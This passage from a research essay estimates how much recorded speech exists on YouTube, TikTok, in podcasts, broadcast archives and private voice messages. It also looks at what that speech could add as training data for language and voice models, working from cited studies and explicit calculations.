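Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured some of this loss for single English sentences. Prosody is the melody of speech: its pitch, pace and loudness. The team trained some classifiers on the text of each sentence and others on the audio, then compared how much each kind reduced the uncertainty about a label such as "sarcastic":

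information = H(label) − H(label given the text or the audio)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers has one bit of entropy. The sarcasm test used 690 lines from television comedies. The other two tests used podcasts, one to identify which of ten emotions a speaker expressed and the other to identify whether a sentence was a question.

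The audio carried more than ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as the text did, but only 2.4 times as much about questions. The ratios are a little misleading because the text gave almost no information about sarcasm. In absolute terms, the audio added 0.20 bits for sarcasm, 0.46 for emotion and 0.38 for questions.

A real transcript would lose less information than these figures suggest. The researchers used question marks in the transcripts to identify questions, then removed the punctuation before training, so a punctuated transcript would have shown which sentences were questions. Their text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and processed one sentence at a time. A modern language model trains on whole conversations, where the surrounding talk often makes a joke obvious. Some of the information in prosody is also in the words. *Quantifying the redundancy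 between prosody and text* (2023) estimated this overlap in English audiobooks by testing how well the text predicts the loudness, length and pitch of each word. Yadavalli and colleagues point out that the size of the overlap doesn't tell us what the remaining information is about.

Transcripts also lose timing. Speakers use pitch and pace to signal that they are about to finish, and listeners murmur agreement or cut in. Most transcripts leave out pauses and overlapping talk, and standard spelling hides the speaker's accent. A voice model needs to handle all of this. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that judges whether someone talking over it wants a turn, changes its volume, speed and emotion on request, and understands 39 Chinese dialects.

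Factual knowledge mostly survives transcription. A lecturer's account of how vaccines work contains the same facts whether she sounds bored or delighted. Sarcasm is an exception, since a mocking remark can read as sincere in a transcript, but it is rare in lectures and news. Transcripts therefore keep most of what a developer short of text needs, but lose much of what a voice model developer wants, such as tone of voice.

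### How text makes up for scarce speech

Developers of voice models are short of audio rather than text. *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares two open datasets. FineWeb, a set of filtered web pages, has 15 trillion tokens. VoxPopuli, one of the larger speech datasets, has 400,000 hours, or 36 billion audio tokens at 25 tokens a second.

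Many voice models therefore begin as text models. Xiaomi started from a text model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on 7.6 trillion tokens, half of them text. Alibaba used text to improve its voice model, which gave worse answers to spoken questions than to the same questions typed. Its engineers collected the model's answers to the typed questions and trained it to give those answers when it heard the questions.

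Zeng and colleagues went further and made speech data out of text. The result is synthetic interleaved data, sequences that switch between written words and audio tokens. They made it in four steps:

1. They built a speech tokeniser by adding a bottleneck to Whisper. Each 0.08 seconds of sound has to pass through it as one of 16,384 codes. Because the network still has to recognise what the speaker said, the codes mainly preserve the words.
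2. They trained a second model on recordings with matching text. Given a piece of writing, it predicts the codes that someone reading it aloud would produce, without generating any sound.
3. They took web pages and selected random stretches, typically around ten words long, until these covered 30% of the text.
4. They replaced each stretch with its predicted codes, left the rest as text, and trained a language model to predict the next token throughout.

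One sample comes from a page about Eugene Van Reed, a 19th-century merchant. The written text breaks off after "played a key role in", and the next 43 tokens are audio, about three and a half seconds of speech saying that he organised the first Japanese migration to Hawaii. The sequence then returns to text for the year, 1868. To predict the year, the model has to connect the audio tokens with what it has learned from text.

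The team produced 600 billion tokens of this data for a training run of 1 trillion tokens. About 372 billion of them are audio tokens, equivalent to 8.3 million hours of speech, which is 12 times the 700,000 hours of unlabelled real speech in the run. The team converted 30% of the text to speech, so the source pages must have held only about 326 billion text tokens. Generating the audio tokens also took little compute. At the reported speed, one server instance with Nvidia's H800 chip would need 172 days, and a hundred would need less than two.

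Without interleaved data, the 9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 2.3% of the spoken questions in a test called Llama Questions when it had to reply in speech. Its score rose to 37% with 100 billion tokens of interleaved data and 51% with 600 billion. Moshi, an earlier voice model, scored 21% after training on ten times as much real speech. For a smaller version of the model, removing all the unlabelled recordings from the training data lowered the score only from 18.3% to 17.7%.

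However, these questions test facts, which the written pages already contained. Web pages contain little evidence of how people hesitate, interrupt or sound when they are angry, so synthetic speech made from them cannot teach a model much about these things. The conversion also introduces errors. When Zeng and colleagues turned the English stretches back into sound and transcribed them, 11.6% of the words were wrong, compared with 3.2% for a standard set of sentences. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) found that a mixture of real and synthetic speech worked better across different speakers than either alone, but models trained only on real speech were better at predicting real speech. It concluded that synthetic data reduces the amount of real speech a developer needs.

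Synthetic interleaved data does not relieve the text data limit, because all the human language in it was already on the web. It uses text to make up for a shortage of speech, which is the reverse of what supporters of transcription propose.

### SODA and the supply of open speech

Large companies can gather their own recordings, but academic researchers mostly depend on public collections. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained SODA, a family of models with up to 4 billion parameters, from scratch on audio and text. They looked for the largest public collections with a transcript for each utterance and chose the English parts of YODAS and Emilia, which both come from YouTube. Together these hold about 300,000 hours of audio, or about 125 billion tokens, counting the transcripts and 100 tokens for each second of audio.

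The team then wrote out every recording in two orders. Putting each transcript before its audio teaches the model to read text aloud, and putting the audio first teaches it to transcribe. The budget is therefore

- 125 billion tokens with the transcript first + 125 billion with the audio first = 250 billion
- 250 billion × 2 passes = 500 billion

The model is trained on each recording about four times, or nearer 3.8 because 5% of the 500 billion tokens are ordinary web text. Manakul and colleagues stopped there because, in earlier experiments on text, repeated data remained useful for up to about four passes.

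The total seems large only because audio is encoded at a high token rate. Transcribed, 300,000 hours of speech comes to about 3.4 billion text tokens, fewer than the filtered YouTube transcripts in the Common Pile contain. Some recordings may also have been used more than four times, because about two-thirds of the Emilia data comes from a subset built from YODAS, and the same recordings could appear in both datasets. Text was not in short supply, since the team used only 25 billion of the roughly 220 billion tokens of web text it had available.

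The shortage was partly the team's choice. They left out languages other than English because the standard tests are in English. They also rejected 44,500 hours of audiobooks after a trial showed that the recordings ruined the model's ability to transcribe, probably because the transcripts lack punctuation and the clips are all similar in length.

A larger model would need much more repetition. Manakul and colleagues found that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with computing power, from about 13 at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 58 at 10²³. Putting 58 in place of 20 in the square-root rule gives

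tokens = √(58 × 10²³ / 6) ≈ 1 trillion

That would mean about eight passes through the same recordings, twice the number the team considered safe, for a model with 17 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 200 times as much computation. Public collections of transcribed English speech are therefore too small for even a medium-sized voice model trained in this way. But 300,000 hours is only about 0.01% of YouTube's running time. The need to repeat recordings is evidence that few are available in open collections with transcripts, but it is a poor measure of how much speech people have recorded.

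### Whether voice training could produce general abilities

Some developers think this third view underestimates speech. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model trained only to predict text could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and a voice model trained on enough speech might make a similar jump. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* reports such a jump and calls it a "GPT-3 moment" for speech. The model could do almost nothing on several tests until it had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, and then its scores rose sharply. The finished model could repeat a sentence in another person's voice when given 16 examples, although its training data did not include that task.

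Most of these new skills concern sound, so they would not replace what a model learns from text. The main test of knowledge was SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a multiple-choice exam in 34 subjects. The model scored 69.1% when it heard the questions and answered aloud, and 72.5% when it read and wrote. This 3.4-point gap is much smaller than those of three rival models, which ranged from 22 to 59 points. It shows that the model can use its knowledge in speech, but that knowledge could have come entirely from the text model it started as. Xiaomi also acknowledges that the training slightly reduced the model's performance on text.

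SODA showed no comparable jump, but it had about 1/300 as many hours of speech, so it is a weak test of what happens at Xiaomi's scale. Manakul and colleagues also trained versions that started from a text model. These made more transcription errors than the versions trained from scratch (17.3% against 7.0% at 1.7 billion parameters), but they stayed ahead in written common-sense reasoning even after 500 billion tokens of mostly audio training.

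Better evidence would come from training two models on the same text, giving one a large amount of real speech as well, and testing both with typed questions about science, history and reasoning. If speech adds general ability, the model trained on speech should score higher, and its lead should persist in larger models. A third model, trained on the same text plus transcripts of the recordings, would show whether the gain came from the sound or only from the extra words. The speech must be real because audio tokens made from the training text would only repeat it.

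*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's previous voice model, describes the closest existing experiment, in which adding audio or visual data produced no measurable gain in language ability. The experiment did not include a version trained on transcripts, and cost prevented Alibaba from repeating it across a full range of model sizes. Alibaba's newer model, Qwen3.5-Omni, scored lower than its text-only counterpart on 12 of 14 text tests, mostly by small margins. Neither result rules out a benefit at a larger scale, but so far the evidence that speech improves general abilities comes from tasks that involve listening or speaking.

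## How much speech is on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube and TikTok probably hold most of the recorded speech that anyone can play online, but neither company publishes how many hours it hosts. Most of what outsiders know about the sites' size comes from a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which worked out how to count videos without the companies' help.

### Guessing video addresses

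Every YouTube video has an 11-character code in its web address. YouTube appears to pick the codes at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, about 18.45 quintillion. Trying random codes will occasionally turn up a real video, and the hit rate gives an estimate of how many videos there are. *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) compares this to dialling random phone numbers. An American area code has ten million possible numbers, so if one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 of the numbers are in use.

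McGrady and colleagues used this method for *Dialing for Videos*, the 2023 study behind Epoch AI's estimate of all online video. They needed 1.87 billion guesses for each video they found, according to the BBC's *How a computer that ‘drunk dials’ videos is exposing YouTube’s secrets* (Germain, 2025). That gives

18.45 quintillion codes ÷ 1.87 billion guesses per video ≈ 9.9 billion videos

as of late 2022. YouTube's search engine ignores the difference between capital and small letters, and with this and other shortcuts each query tested about 32,000 codes at once. Collecting 10,016 videos still took months. With a sample of that size, chance alone would move the total by only about 2% either way. The average length of a video is less certain, because a few day-long livestreams can shift it.

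The group has since switched to random prefix sampling, a faster technique that other researchers proposed in 2011. When a video's code contains a hyphen, YouTube's search engine indexes the characters before it as a separate term, so a search for a short random string with a hyphen finds videos whose codes start that way. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that a YouTube sample now takes only a few hours. The technique misses every code without a hyphen, and nobody outside Google knows whether the search engine leaves out other videos. The group compared the results with its slower sample and found them similar enough to rely on.

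### From 14 billion videos to 29 billion

The table lists the main estimates in order. The average length in the last row is the total running time divided by the number of videos.

| Date | Source | Videos | Average length | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Massachusetts group | about 14 billion public | 615 seconds | 2.39 billion |
| Mid-2024 | Massachusetts group | about 15 billion public | 558 seconds | 2.33 billion |
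| April 2025 | YouTube | over 20 billion uploaded | not given | not given |
| April 2025 | Massachusetts group | 19.4 billion public | not given | not given |
| December 2025 | Omdia | 29 billion | 305 seconds | 2.45 billion |

In April 2025, YouTube announced how many videos people had uploaded, which may include some they later deleted or made private. The Massachusetts group counts only public videos, and its count is the relevant one here because outside developers can download only those. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) report in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* that they reran their estimate the day after the announcement and got 19.4 billion. They suspect that uploads were well above 20 billion and that YouTube rounded down to match its 20th anniversary. If so, the small gap between the two counts is weak evidence of how many videos people have removed.

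The last row comes from the market research firm Omdia. The Cyprus Mail reports Omdia's figures as 29 billion videos and 280,000 years of footage. The number of videos has doubled since 2023, but the total running time has barely changed, so the average length must have halved.

Much of this is due to Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical videos, which make up over 90% of new uploads according to Omdia. If 90% of the 14 billion videos added since mid-2024 were Shorts of 30 seconds each, and the rest ran for 558 seconds, the new videos would average 83 seconds and add about 320 million hours. The average for the whole site would fall to about 330 seconds, nine-tenths of the way to Omdia's figure.

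The remaining tenth is harder to explain. To match Omdia's total, the new videos would have to average only 33 seconds. Even if Shorts had zero length, the other 10% of new videos could average at most five and a half minutes. But YouTube reports uploads of more than 500 hours of video a minute and more than 20 million videos a day, or about 130 seconds per video. At 500 hours a minute, eighteen months of uploads would have added about 390 million hours and brought the total to 2.7 billion, minus deletions. Omdia's running time may therefore be about 10% too low.

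Omdia's count of videos may be too high. YouTube would have needed 38 million new public videos a day to grow from 19.4 billion in April 2025 to 29 billion at the end of December. In a later version of its press page, which cites data from January 2026, YouTube still put uploads at just over 20 million a day. The Cyprus Mail also reports that 25% of "all 2025 YouTube videos" were uploaded in the first ten months of that year. This makes little sense as written and probably means a quarter of all videos on YouTube. That would be about 7 billion videos, or 24 million a day, which is much closer to YouTube's figure. At that rate, Omdia's count for April would have been about 23 billion, 3.6 billion more than the Massachusetts group found.

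So the two organisations probably count differently. Omdia sells the full report, and its public abstract describes the method only as "innovative sampling methodology". The difference barely changes the estimated amount of speech. If the extra 3.6 billion videos are 30-second Shorts, they hold only 30 million hours, about 1% of the total. YouTube has around 2.4 billion hours of public video, possibly 2.7 billion.

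### How much of the running time is speech

At 11,250 transcript tokens an hour, 2.4 billion hours of continuous talk would come to 27 trillion tokens. The real number is lower because many videos contain no talk. Members of the Massachusetts group watched about a thousand videos from their random sample. About 16% consisted mainly of still images, and Germain reports that more than 40% had music and no speech. Fewer than 60% therefore had speech, and those videos also have pauses, music and stretches of action.

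However, this is a share of videos, and we need a share of hours. Half of all YouTube videos are shorter than 64 seconds. Even if they all ran for the full 64 seconds, they would make up only 5% or 6% of the site's running time. Most of the hours are in a minority of long videos, and we can learn little about those from a sample that counts every video equally. Lectures, church services, council meetings and game livestreams are long and full of talk, which would raise the share of hours with speech above the share of videos with speech, while concerts, hours-long music mixes and silent game footage would lower it.

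My best guess is that the two effects roughly cancel, but no published measurement confirms it.

 A reasonable middle assumption is that speech appears in 60% of the running time and fills two-thirds of that, or 40% overall.

| Share of running time that is speech | Hours of speech | Transcript tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 billion | 27 trillion |
| 60% | 1.4 billion | 16 trillion |
| 40% | 960 million | 11 trillion |
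| 25% | 600 million | 7 trillion |

The middle estimate of 11 trillion tokens is about 2% of the text on the indexed web. If YouTube holds 2.7 billion hours of video, each estimate rises by an eighth, which is much less than the uncertainty about how much of that video contains speech.

Data on what people watch cannot narrow this range. Omdia found that music videos account for 33% of viewing time on YouTube, news for 10% and video podcasts for 5%. But the most popular 1% of videos draw 91% of all viewing, so these percentages describe a tiny fraction of the videos on YouTube. Uploaders' labels don't help much either. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* found that just under 13% of videos were labeled as gaming, but when people watched a subsample, more than twice that share were about games. Most uploaders had left their videos in the default category, "people and blogs".

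Poor sound will reduce the usable amount further. Only about 18% of the videos the group watched had high-quality sound. The group found that background music, cheap microphones and people talking over one another interfere with speech recognition. Whisper sometimes labelled unintelligible noise as Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. Anyone using Whisper to measure the share of speech would therefore need to check that it was not transcribing noise as words. YouTube's captions could not replace Whisper for this purpose, because more than half of videos have none.

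### Which languages people speak

English is the most common language on YouTube, but most videos are in other languages. Zuckerman and McGrady estimate that 28% of videos are in English, and Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi are also common. Other estimates for English range from 20% to 40%, depending on which language-detection software researchers use and how they treat videos in which it detects no language. If English videos have average length and an average amount of speech, they contain about 3 trillion tokens, which is 28% of the middle estimate.

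A language's share of videos can overstate its share of speech. Hindi accounts for roughly a tenth of the videos with a detectable language, but *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) found that Hindi videos are much shorter than those in English, Spanish or Russian. More than half of its Hindi sample dated from 2023. The paper suggests that Indians who had been making short videos on TikTok moved to YouTube after India banned TikTok in 2020. Even if Hindi videos were only a tenth as long as the average, they would total about 24 million hours, 300 times as much as the Hindi video that IndicLLMSuite transcribed.

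About 20 languages each account for at least 1% of YouTube. If a language accounts for 1%, its videos are of average length, and they contain speech 40% of the time, their transcripts would total roughly 100 billion tokens at the English rate. That is about 90 times what IndicLLMSuite obtained from speech in all its languages. YouTube could therefore matter a great deal for languages with tens of millions of speakers and little written text, but less for languages such as Fongbe, which fall far below 1%.

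### TikTok

TikTok's video codes are also 64 bits long, but they are easier to guess because the first 32 bits record the second at which someone posted the video. Some of the remaining bits are the same across videos. Zheng and colleagues pick a random second since TikTok's launch, keep those shared bits fixed and try tens of thousands of combinations of the others. They repeat this for many seconds, and a full sample takes months. TikTok offers researchers an official tool with a random option, but Zheng and colleagues cite an audit in which more than 55% of the videos it returned were posted on Saturdays.

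*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) used the structure of the codes to collect more than 99% of the posts from one full hour, along with those from one minute in every hour of a day. It estimates that people made 269 million posts that day, about 13 times the number of videos that YouTube receives. If each post lasted 35 to 40 seconds, as Educating Silicon assumed, a day's posts would total about 2.8 million hours, almost four times what YouTube receives at 500 hours a minute.

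Educating Silicon's 2024 estimate of 250 billion TikTok videos is probably out of date. At 269 million new videos a day, two more years would add nearly 200 billion, for a total of about 450 billion. These videos would run for about 4.7 billion hours, nearly twice as long as everything on YouTube. This is a rough upper figure, since some posts are photo slideshows and people delete many others.

TikTok probably yields much less new text per hour than YouTube. The app lets users attach an existing sound to their own video, so thousands of clips can share the same song, joke or line of film dialogue. A developer would transcribe that sound once and discard the copies. Each tenth of TikTok's running time that contains original speech would add about 5 trillion tokens. Nobody appears to have published that share, so TikTok could add a little to YouTube's total or more than double it. YouTube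 has duplicates too, because some channels repost other people's videos, and the estimates above include them.

### AI-generated videos

Omdia names AI-generated content as one reason for YouTube's recent growth, though the press reports don't say how much of YouTube it makes up. If a synthetic voice reads a script that a language model wrote, a developer who transcribes the audio will get synthetic text and might not notice.

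For now, such videos can make up only a small part of YouTube, because uploads since mid-2024 account for roughly 5% to 15% of its running time, depending on whether one uses Omdia's total or YouTube's upload rate. AI-generated speech is a bigger problem for future growth. At 500 hours a minute, YouTube gains about 260 million hours a year. If 40% of that time contains speech, it would yield 1.2 trillion tokens a year, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3, and an unknown share of that speech will be AI-generated.

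### Why outsiders may soon know less

The next step would be to measure how many hours of speech a random sample of videos contains. Zheng and colleagues already download the audio of each video they find, use Whisper to identify the language, and then delete the audio. Before deleting it, they could also run a speech detector and record how many seconds of speech each video contains.

But YouTube has made such downloads harder. Its terms of service limit them, and it now also slows or blocks internet addresses that send many automated requests. Zheng and colleagues attribute this at least partly to companies that scrape YouTube for AI training data. YouTube has also begun to replace its standard video streaming system with one of its own, which hides the direct links to video and audio files. yt-dlp, the free program the group uses for downloads, is now unreliable and frequently stops working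 altogether. The group can still find videos through the search engine, so counting them should be easier than measuring their length, language or speech.

Google could settle the question by publishing the total hours of speech in public YouTube videos, with duplicates removed and ideally broken down by language. It already runs automatic captioning on many uploads, so it should be able to produce a good estimate. A total of one billion hours would confirm the middle estimate of about 11 trillion tokens, and two billion would double it. Google has shown little interest in publishing such figures. It declined to comment on the BBC's statistics, and the later version of YouTube's press page no longer gives the total number of videos.

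## How much speech is in podcasts, broadcast archives and private recordings

Podcasts are much easier to count than YouTube videos because each show has a public feed, a file that lists its episodes and links to their audio. Several organisations use these feeds to keep running totals. Broadcast archives publish figures on their collections, but often count programmes rather than hours. Private speech, such as voice messages and phone calls, is the hardest to measure and by far the largest source.

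### Podcasts

Podcasts were the largest item in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of public audio. A footnote takes a count of 143 million episodes from the Podcast Index, an open directory of feeds, and uses an average length of about 40 minutes:

- 143 million episodes × 40 minutes ≈ 95 million hours
- 95 million hours × 11,250 tokens an hour ≈ 1.07 trillion transcript tokens

The directory has grown since then. Libsyn (2026), a podcast hosting company, puts it at 166 million episodes from 4.72 million shows. *Podcast Stats* (2026), from the podcast search engine Listen Notes, lists 192.9 million episodes but only 3.8 million shows. Its episode count is probably higher partly because Listen Notes keeps records of episodes that have disappeared from the feeds. Many feeds limit how many episodes they list, so older ones become unavailable (Lewis, *Podcast Index Statistics*). A developer needs a working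 link to the audio, so 166 million is the more useful count.

The average of 40 minutes matters as much as the count, and it can be checked against podcast transcripts. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024), in *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, tried to collect every English-language episode from May and June 2020 that was still in a public feed. They downloaded 1.3 million episodes from 247,000 shows and transcribed them with a small version of Whisper. After discarding failed transcriptions, they had 1.1 million transcripts containing 6.6 billion words. That is about 6,000 words an episode, or 40 minutes of talk at 150 words a minute.

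This count of words is better evidence than a running time, because it already leaves out music and silence. It gives 7,500 transcript tokens per episode, and therefore

166 million episodes × 7,500 tokens ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

if other years and languages resemble English in mid-2020. Using the Listen Notes count instead would give 1.4 trillion. Either way, all the world's podcasts would add less than 0.3% to the text on the indexed web.

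Some of those words are counted more than once. Podcast companies insert the same advertisements into many shows, and Litterer and colleagues found that their software had labelled the actor Ryan Reynolds as a podcast host because he appears in a common advertisement. Many podcasts are also on YouTube, so adding the podcast and YouTube totals would count some conversations twice.

Religion was the most common category in the collection, and the vast majority of episodes in that category were recorded Christian sermons. Of the episodes that Litterer and colleagues separated by speaker, 37% had only one voice. Sermons and solo lectures are closer to written prose than conversations are, so they are easier to transcribe but perhaps less distinctive as training text.

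English accounts for 61% of the shows that Listen Notes tracks, compared with about 28% of YouTube videos. Listen Notes names 20 languages, and all other languages together account for 2.8% of the shows. If they also accounted for 2.8% of the words, they would supply about 35 billion tokens, roughly 30 times what IndicLLMSuite obtained from speech. But those tokens would be spread over thousands of languages, so the speakers who most need more text in their own language would get very little.

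Podcasting has also stopped growing. Listen Notes counts 31.3 million new episodes in 2020 and 27.1 million in 2025, and the figures up to late August point to about 26 million in 2026. Livewire's *Top Podcast Hosting Companies by Episode Share (May 2026)* (2026) found about 1.9 million new episodes in May, a rate of 23 million a year, excluding shows known to be computer-generated. At 7,500 tokens each, 27 million episodes add about 200 billion tokens a year. YouTube probably gains as much speech in a year as there is in all the podcasts now in the feeds.

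A developer who waits may also find fewer episodes than podcasters published. Listen Notes' total for 2020 implies about 5.2 million new episodes in two months. About 3.2 million of those would be in English if English's share of episodes matched its share of shows. Litterer and colleagues could download only 1.3 million. Differences in how the two directories count may explain some of the gap, but some episodes had probably already disappeared.

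Researchers' access to ready-made collections has been unreliable too. Spotify once shared a dataset of 200,000 podcasts, half in English and half in Portuguese, but it no longer maintains it or gives new users access. Litterer and colleagues release their transcripts for non-commercial use but do not redistribute the audio, so a company building a voice model would have to download the recordings from the podcast feeds.

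### AI-generated podcasts

Software can now write a podcast script, read it aloud in a synthetic voice and publish the result without anyone listening to it. Shows made this way are common among new podcasts, though estimates of how common vary:

- Listen Notes removed about 61,000 AI-generated shows in the twelve months to July 2026, a quarter of all the new shows it found.
- The Podcast Index flagged 39% of the new shows in one nine-day period as possibly AI-generated, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in The Verge's *It’s not just music, AI is threatening to overtake human podcasters, too*.
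- On one day in April 2026, the Podcast Index flagged 45.7% of new shows and judged only 44.6% likely to be legitimate, as Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* reports.

The Podcast Index uses AI to spot these shows, so its figures will include some mistakes. The figures are also shares of new shows, while most new episodes may come from older shows that people make. If each of the 61,000 shows released ten episodes before Listen Notes removed it, they would total 610,000 episodes, or about 2% of a year's output. At 50 episodes each, they would total 3 million, or about 10%. Nobody has published the real average, and detection misses some shows, but 2% to 10% is a more plausible range for the share of episodes than 25% to 45%.

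These numbers can change quickly. The best-known producer, Inception Point AI, reportedly published 3,000 episodes a week, which would be 156,000 a year, or about 0.6% of all new episodes. On one day in April it launched 325 shows, almost a fifth of all shows launched that day. But by September its network had only 300 active shows, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026), and the company had stopped trying to make money from them. Its chief executive said some of the publicity was meant to get attention, but she denied that the catalogue itself was a stunt.

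Other producers may replace it. *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (Podnews, 2026) reported in November that Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, can research a podcast, record it with artificial voices and host it on Meta's servers. Podnews had already found more than 20 such shows.

Transcripts of these podcasts would make poor training data even apart from the problem of models learning from other models' text. Podnews found a Spanish biography series by Inception Point AI in which an AI tool interrupts the narration to ask repeatedly, in English, for clarification. Another episode ends with an apology in English for being unable to assist with the request.

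For now, AI-generated episodes are a small share of the whole catalogue. Episodes from 2025 and 2026 make up 23% of those Listen Notes has recorded, so even if a tenth of them were AI-generated, that would be only about 2% of the total. A developer can reduce that share further by excluding shows that the Podcast Index's public list marks as spam or low-effort AI. YouTube offers outsiders no equally convenient way to filter. The outlook for new material is worse, because people are also starting fewer shows. Listen Notes counted 20,132 new human-made podcasts in January 2026 and 7,837 in July.

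### Broadcast archives

Radio and television stations put out far more speech than podcasters do, but only the recordings someone decided to keep survive. France's Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA) has one of the most complete collections, with 27.5 million hours of radio and television at the end of 2023 (INA, 2024).

The total covers two collections that would be very different as training data. The professional archive holds about 2.5 million hours, mainly programmes from France's public broadcasters, which INA sells to film-makers and news organisations. The other 25 million hours come mostly from legal deposit, under which the state keeps a copy of what stations broadcast. INA has recorded stations directly off the air since 2002, according to the programme of PMC Seminar 2026 (2026), a technical conference.

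The figures in Alquier, in *IA x INA*, a set of slides from the institute, make it possible to work out how selective this recording is. INA covers 101 television channels and 82 radio stations, and the collection grows by 1.5 million hours a year. Recording all of them without a break would produce

183 channels × 8,760 hours a year ≈ 1.6 million hours

INA records almost everything, so its 25 million hours include songs, repeats, football matches, and the same advertisements many times over. Assuming speech fills half the time, the whole collection of 27.5 million hours would yield about 155 billion tokens at the English rate. Removing repeats would lower that, perhaps by a lot. The professional archive would yield only 14 billion on the same assumption, but a larger share of it would be new, scripted and edited material.

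INA has also saved 5.8 million hours of video from the web. Much of this may duplicate what is on YouTube and similar sites, so it should not count as an additional source.

The main practical obstacle for many older archives is digitisation, which has to happen before a speech recogniser can transcribe the tapes. INA began digitising in 1999 and now has all its collections in digital form. Its president told a parliamentary inquiry that it is the only public body in the world to have preserved almost all of its audiovisual heritage, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026). INA's president is not an independent source, but if the claim is even roughly right, other countries have lost recordings or still have a digitisation backlog.

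The BBC is harder to compare because its published figures are not in hours. Britain's Royal Television Society reports that the BBC's television archive contains more than half a million unique programmes and that 85% of them are digital, which leaves about 75,000 to convert. If programmes average 45 minutes, the archive would hold about 375,000 hours. INA's collection must be larger in hours, although the society calls the BBC's the largest broadcast archive in the world. Half a million programmes would have to average 55 hours each to match INA's whole collection, and five hours each to match its professional archive alone.

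The BBC also has a great deal of radio. Learning on Screen's *How to Access BBC Archive Content* says the digitised television and radio archive contains millions of programmes. That probably means one or two million hours. Schools and universities that belong to Learning on Screen can order copies. The trade magazine Broadcast reports that the BBC moved 16 million "assets" to cloud storage, but this figure can't be converted into hours because an asset could be a complete programme or a few seconds of film.

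An archive can also help by making other recordings easier to transcribe. The National Library of Norway trained its own version of Whisper, called NB-Whisper, on about 66,000 hours of Norwegian speech. The training data included subtitled television, parliamentary debates and audiobooks, which all come with text that roughly matches the sound. Those hours would yield only about 740 million tokens, and much of the text already existed. The larger benefit is a recogniser that works well on Norwegian recordings that have no transcript.

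France's archives also allow a rough estimate for the whole world. France has about 0.8% of the world's people, so if every country kept as many hours per person as France, archives would hold about 3.4 billion hours. That must be far too high, since recording nearly two hundred stations around the clock is expensive (INA received €88.6 million in public funding in 2022) and many countries have fewer stations to record. If the rest of the world kept a tenth as much per person, the total would be about 370 million hours. If half of that were speech, it would come to 2 trillion tokens.

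The one-tenth share is a guess, but even 3.4 billion hours would yield only about 19 trillion tokens, less than 4% of the indexed web. Broadcast archives are more attractive for their content than for their size. They offer professional speakers, clear sound, and decades of interviews that may never have appeared in print.

### Voice messages and calls

In another footnote, Epoch AI says that private datasets probably contain more audio than public ones. It gives the example of WhatsApp, where it says users send 7 billion voice notes a year. It estimates that these amount to 100 billion to 1 trillion seconds of speech a year, or 1 to 10 trillion over ten years.

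WhatsApp users send 7 billion voice messages every day, according to WhatsApp (2022) and *New Voice Message Features on WhatsApp*, from WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Epoch AI treats this as a yearly figure, so its total is too low by a factor of 365.

Its range of seconds implies that the average message lasts between 14 and 143 seconds. Keeping those lengths and correcting the period gives

- 7 billion × 365 ≈ 2.6 trillion messages a year
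- 2.6 trillion × 14 to 143 seconds ≈ 10 to 100 billion hours a year

At the upper message length, people record enough WhatsApp voice messages to match YouTube's 2.4 billion hours of public video every nine days, and at the lower length, every three months. A year of messages would come to between 110 trillion and 1,140 trillion transcript tokens, compared with about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web.

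The upper end looks too high. WhatsApp had more than 2 billion users by 2020 (Jenkins, 2020, *Billions use WhatsApp, but it makes little money*), so 7 billion messages a day is about three and a half per user. At 143 seconds each, users would record an average of more than eight minutes a day, even counting those who never send any. At 14 seconds each, the average would be 50 seconds a day. An average message length of 30 seconds seems more realistic, though this is only an assumption. It would give 21 billion hours of speech and about 240 trillion tokens a year. Some messages are forwarded copies, which would add no new words.

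With this correction, voice messages go from a minor item to the largest body of recorded speech in any of these estimates. A developer could not easily collect them, because every message is end-to-end encrypted and only the sender's and recipients' devices have the keys to play it. WhatsApp relays the messages but cannot listen to them. To train on them, Meta would have to obtain the recordings from people's phones or weaken the encryption, which it advertises as permanent.

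Epoch AI multiplies a year's total by ten, which gives the amount people have sent. People can also delete their messages, so less than that may still exist.

The lack of access to voice messages probably limits language models most outside English. Meta recommends voice messages for relatives who prefer to avoid typing, and many speakers of languages with little written text share that preference. Someone who has never written Fongbe can still send a voice message in it. For such languages, voice messages may well be the largest collection of everyday speech, but developers can access almost none of it.

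The volume of calls is similar. Jenkins reports that WhatsApp users spent 15 billion minutes on voice and video calls at a peak in April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdowns. The article doesn't state the period, but it is almost certainly a day. That would be seven and a half minutes for each of 2 billion users, which is believable for a lockdown. If the figure covered a month, the average user would have talked for only 15 seconds a day.

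At that rate, calls would total 91 billion hours a year, though people presumably spent less time on calls in ordinary years. Each minute of a two-person call may also be counted twice, once for each user. More importantly, most calls are never recorded, whereas a voice message has to be stored until the recipient plays it. Companies record many meetings and customer service calls, but reliable totals in hours are hard to find.

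### How much people say in a day

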